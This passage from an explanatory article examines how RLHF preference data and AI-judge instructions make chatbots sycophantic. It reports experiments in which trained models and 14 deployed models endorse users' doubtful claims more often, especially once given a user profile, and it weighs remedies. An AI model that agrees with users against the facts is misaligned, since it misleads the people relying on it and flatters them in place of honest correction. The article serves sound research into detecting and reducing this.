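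Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, and the judges' instructions can also lead them to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write scoring instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" told the judge to reward answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that emphasized the value and one with a judge that favored its opposite.

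After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize a value failed to challenge the user when they should have 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for their counterparts. The 2.95-point difference was small, but it grew steadily during training and went in the same direction for all 20 values, which the researchers had picked because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows how a harmless-sounding instruction can cause the problem, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

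Information about the user can also make a chatbot more agreeable after training. The same researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to get a chatbot to endorse a doubtful claim by an invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

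The researchers built the messages around the people in the profiles, so the effect is probably larger than it would be with a real user's profile. But the profiles contained no new evidence about the claims. A chatbot that remembers its user's politics or diet may agree more often with a weak moral argument even if its preference data were perfectly balanced.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to use independent raters from a wide range of backgrounds, which would keep a user's own belief bias out of the ratings. But an evenly divided group's biases cancel only on average, and on questions where most people agree, the chatbot will still learn the majority's view. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that one person's choices also shift systematically with their condition while rating, which recruiting a more varied group wouldn't fix.

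A second remedy is to rebalance the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for different kinds of claims and reweighting it where raters reward undeserved agreement. In the first example, developers could give each choice of a correction 55/45 times the weight of each choice of agreement, which would close the reward gap. But they would need to know which claims called for correction, and the Meta grader can't identify those for questions of value. For moral questions, developers could instead write each prompt twice, once with the user for a position and once against it, and check that the same answer gets the same reward both times. This would detect a reward that follows the user's opinion, but not one that always favors the same side.

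The third remedy is to ask raters to judge an answer's reasoning separately from its verdict, since a single rating combines the two. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a balanced answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, which received ratings of 87 and 54. A rater could reasonably call that answer fair or evasive, and the rating doesn't show which. Raters can also record their reasons, as they did in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), where they noted whether they had chosen an answer for being more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful. But a rater who likes a verdict may sincerely call the answer more accurate, and Taber and Lodge found that people told to set their feelings aside still showed a large bias.

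Developers could show raters two answers with the same verdict and ask which argues for it better. Liking the verdict would then favor neither answer, so raters wouldn't have to set their own views aside. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, such pairs can't create a reward gap between agreeing and correcting. Raters might judge both answers leniently, but experiments by Deans-Browne and colleagues suggest they would still rank them sensibly. Readers in those experiments marked down flawed arguments about as much whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

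Neither research team tried this. It also wouldn't teach a chatbot which verdict to give, because people would be choosing between answers with the same verdict. On a question like eating meat, developers would have to decide separately whether the chatbot should take a side.
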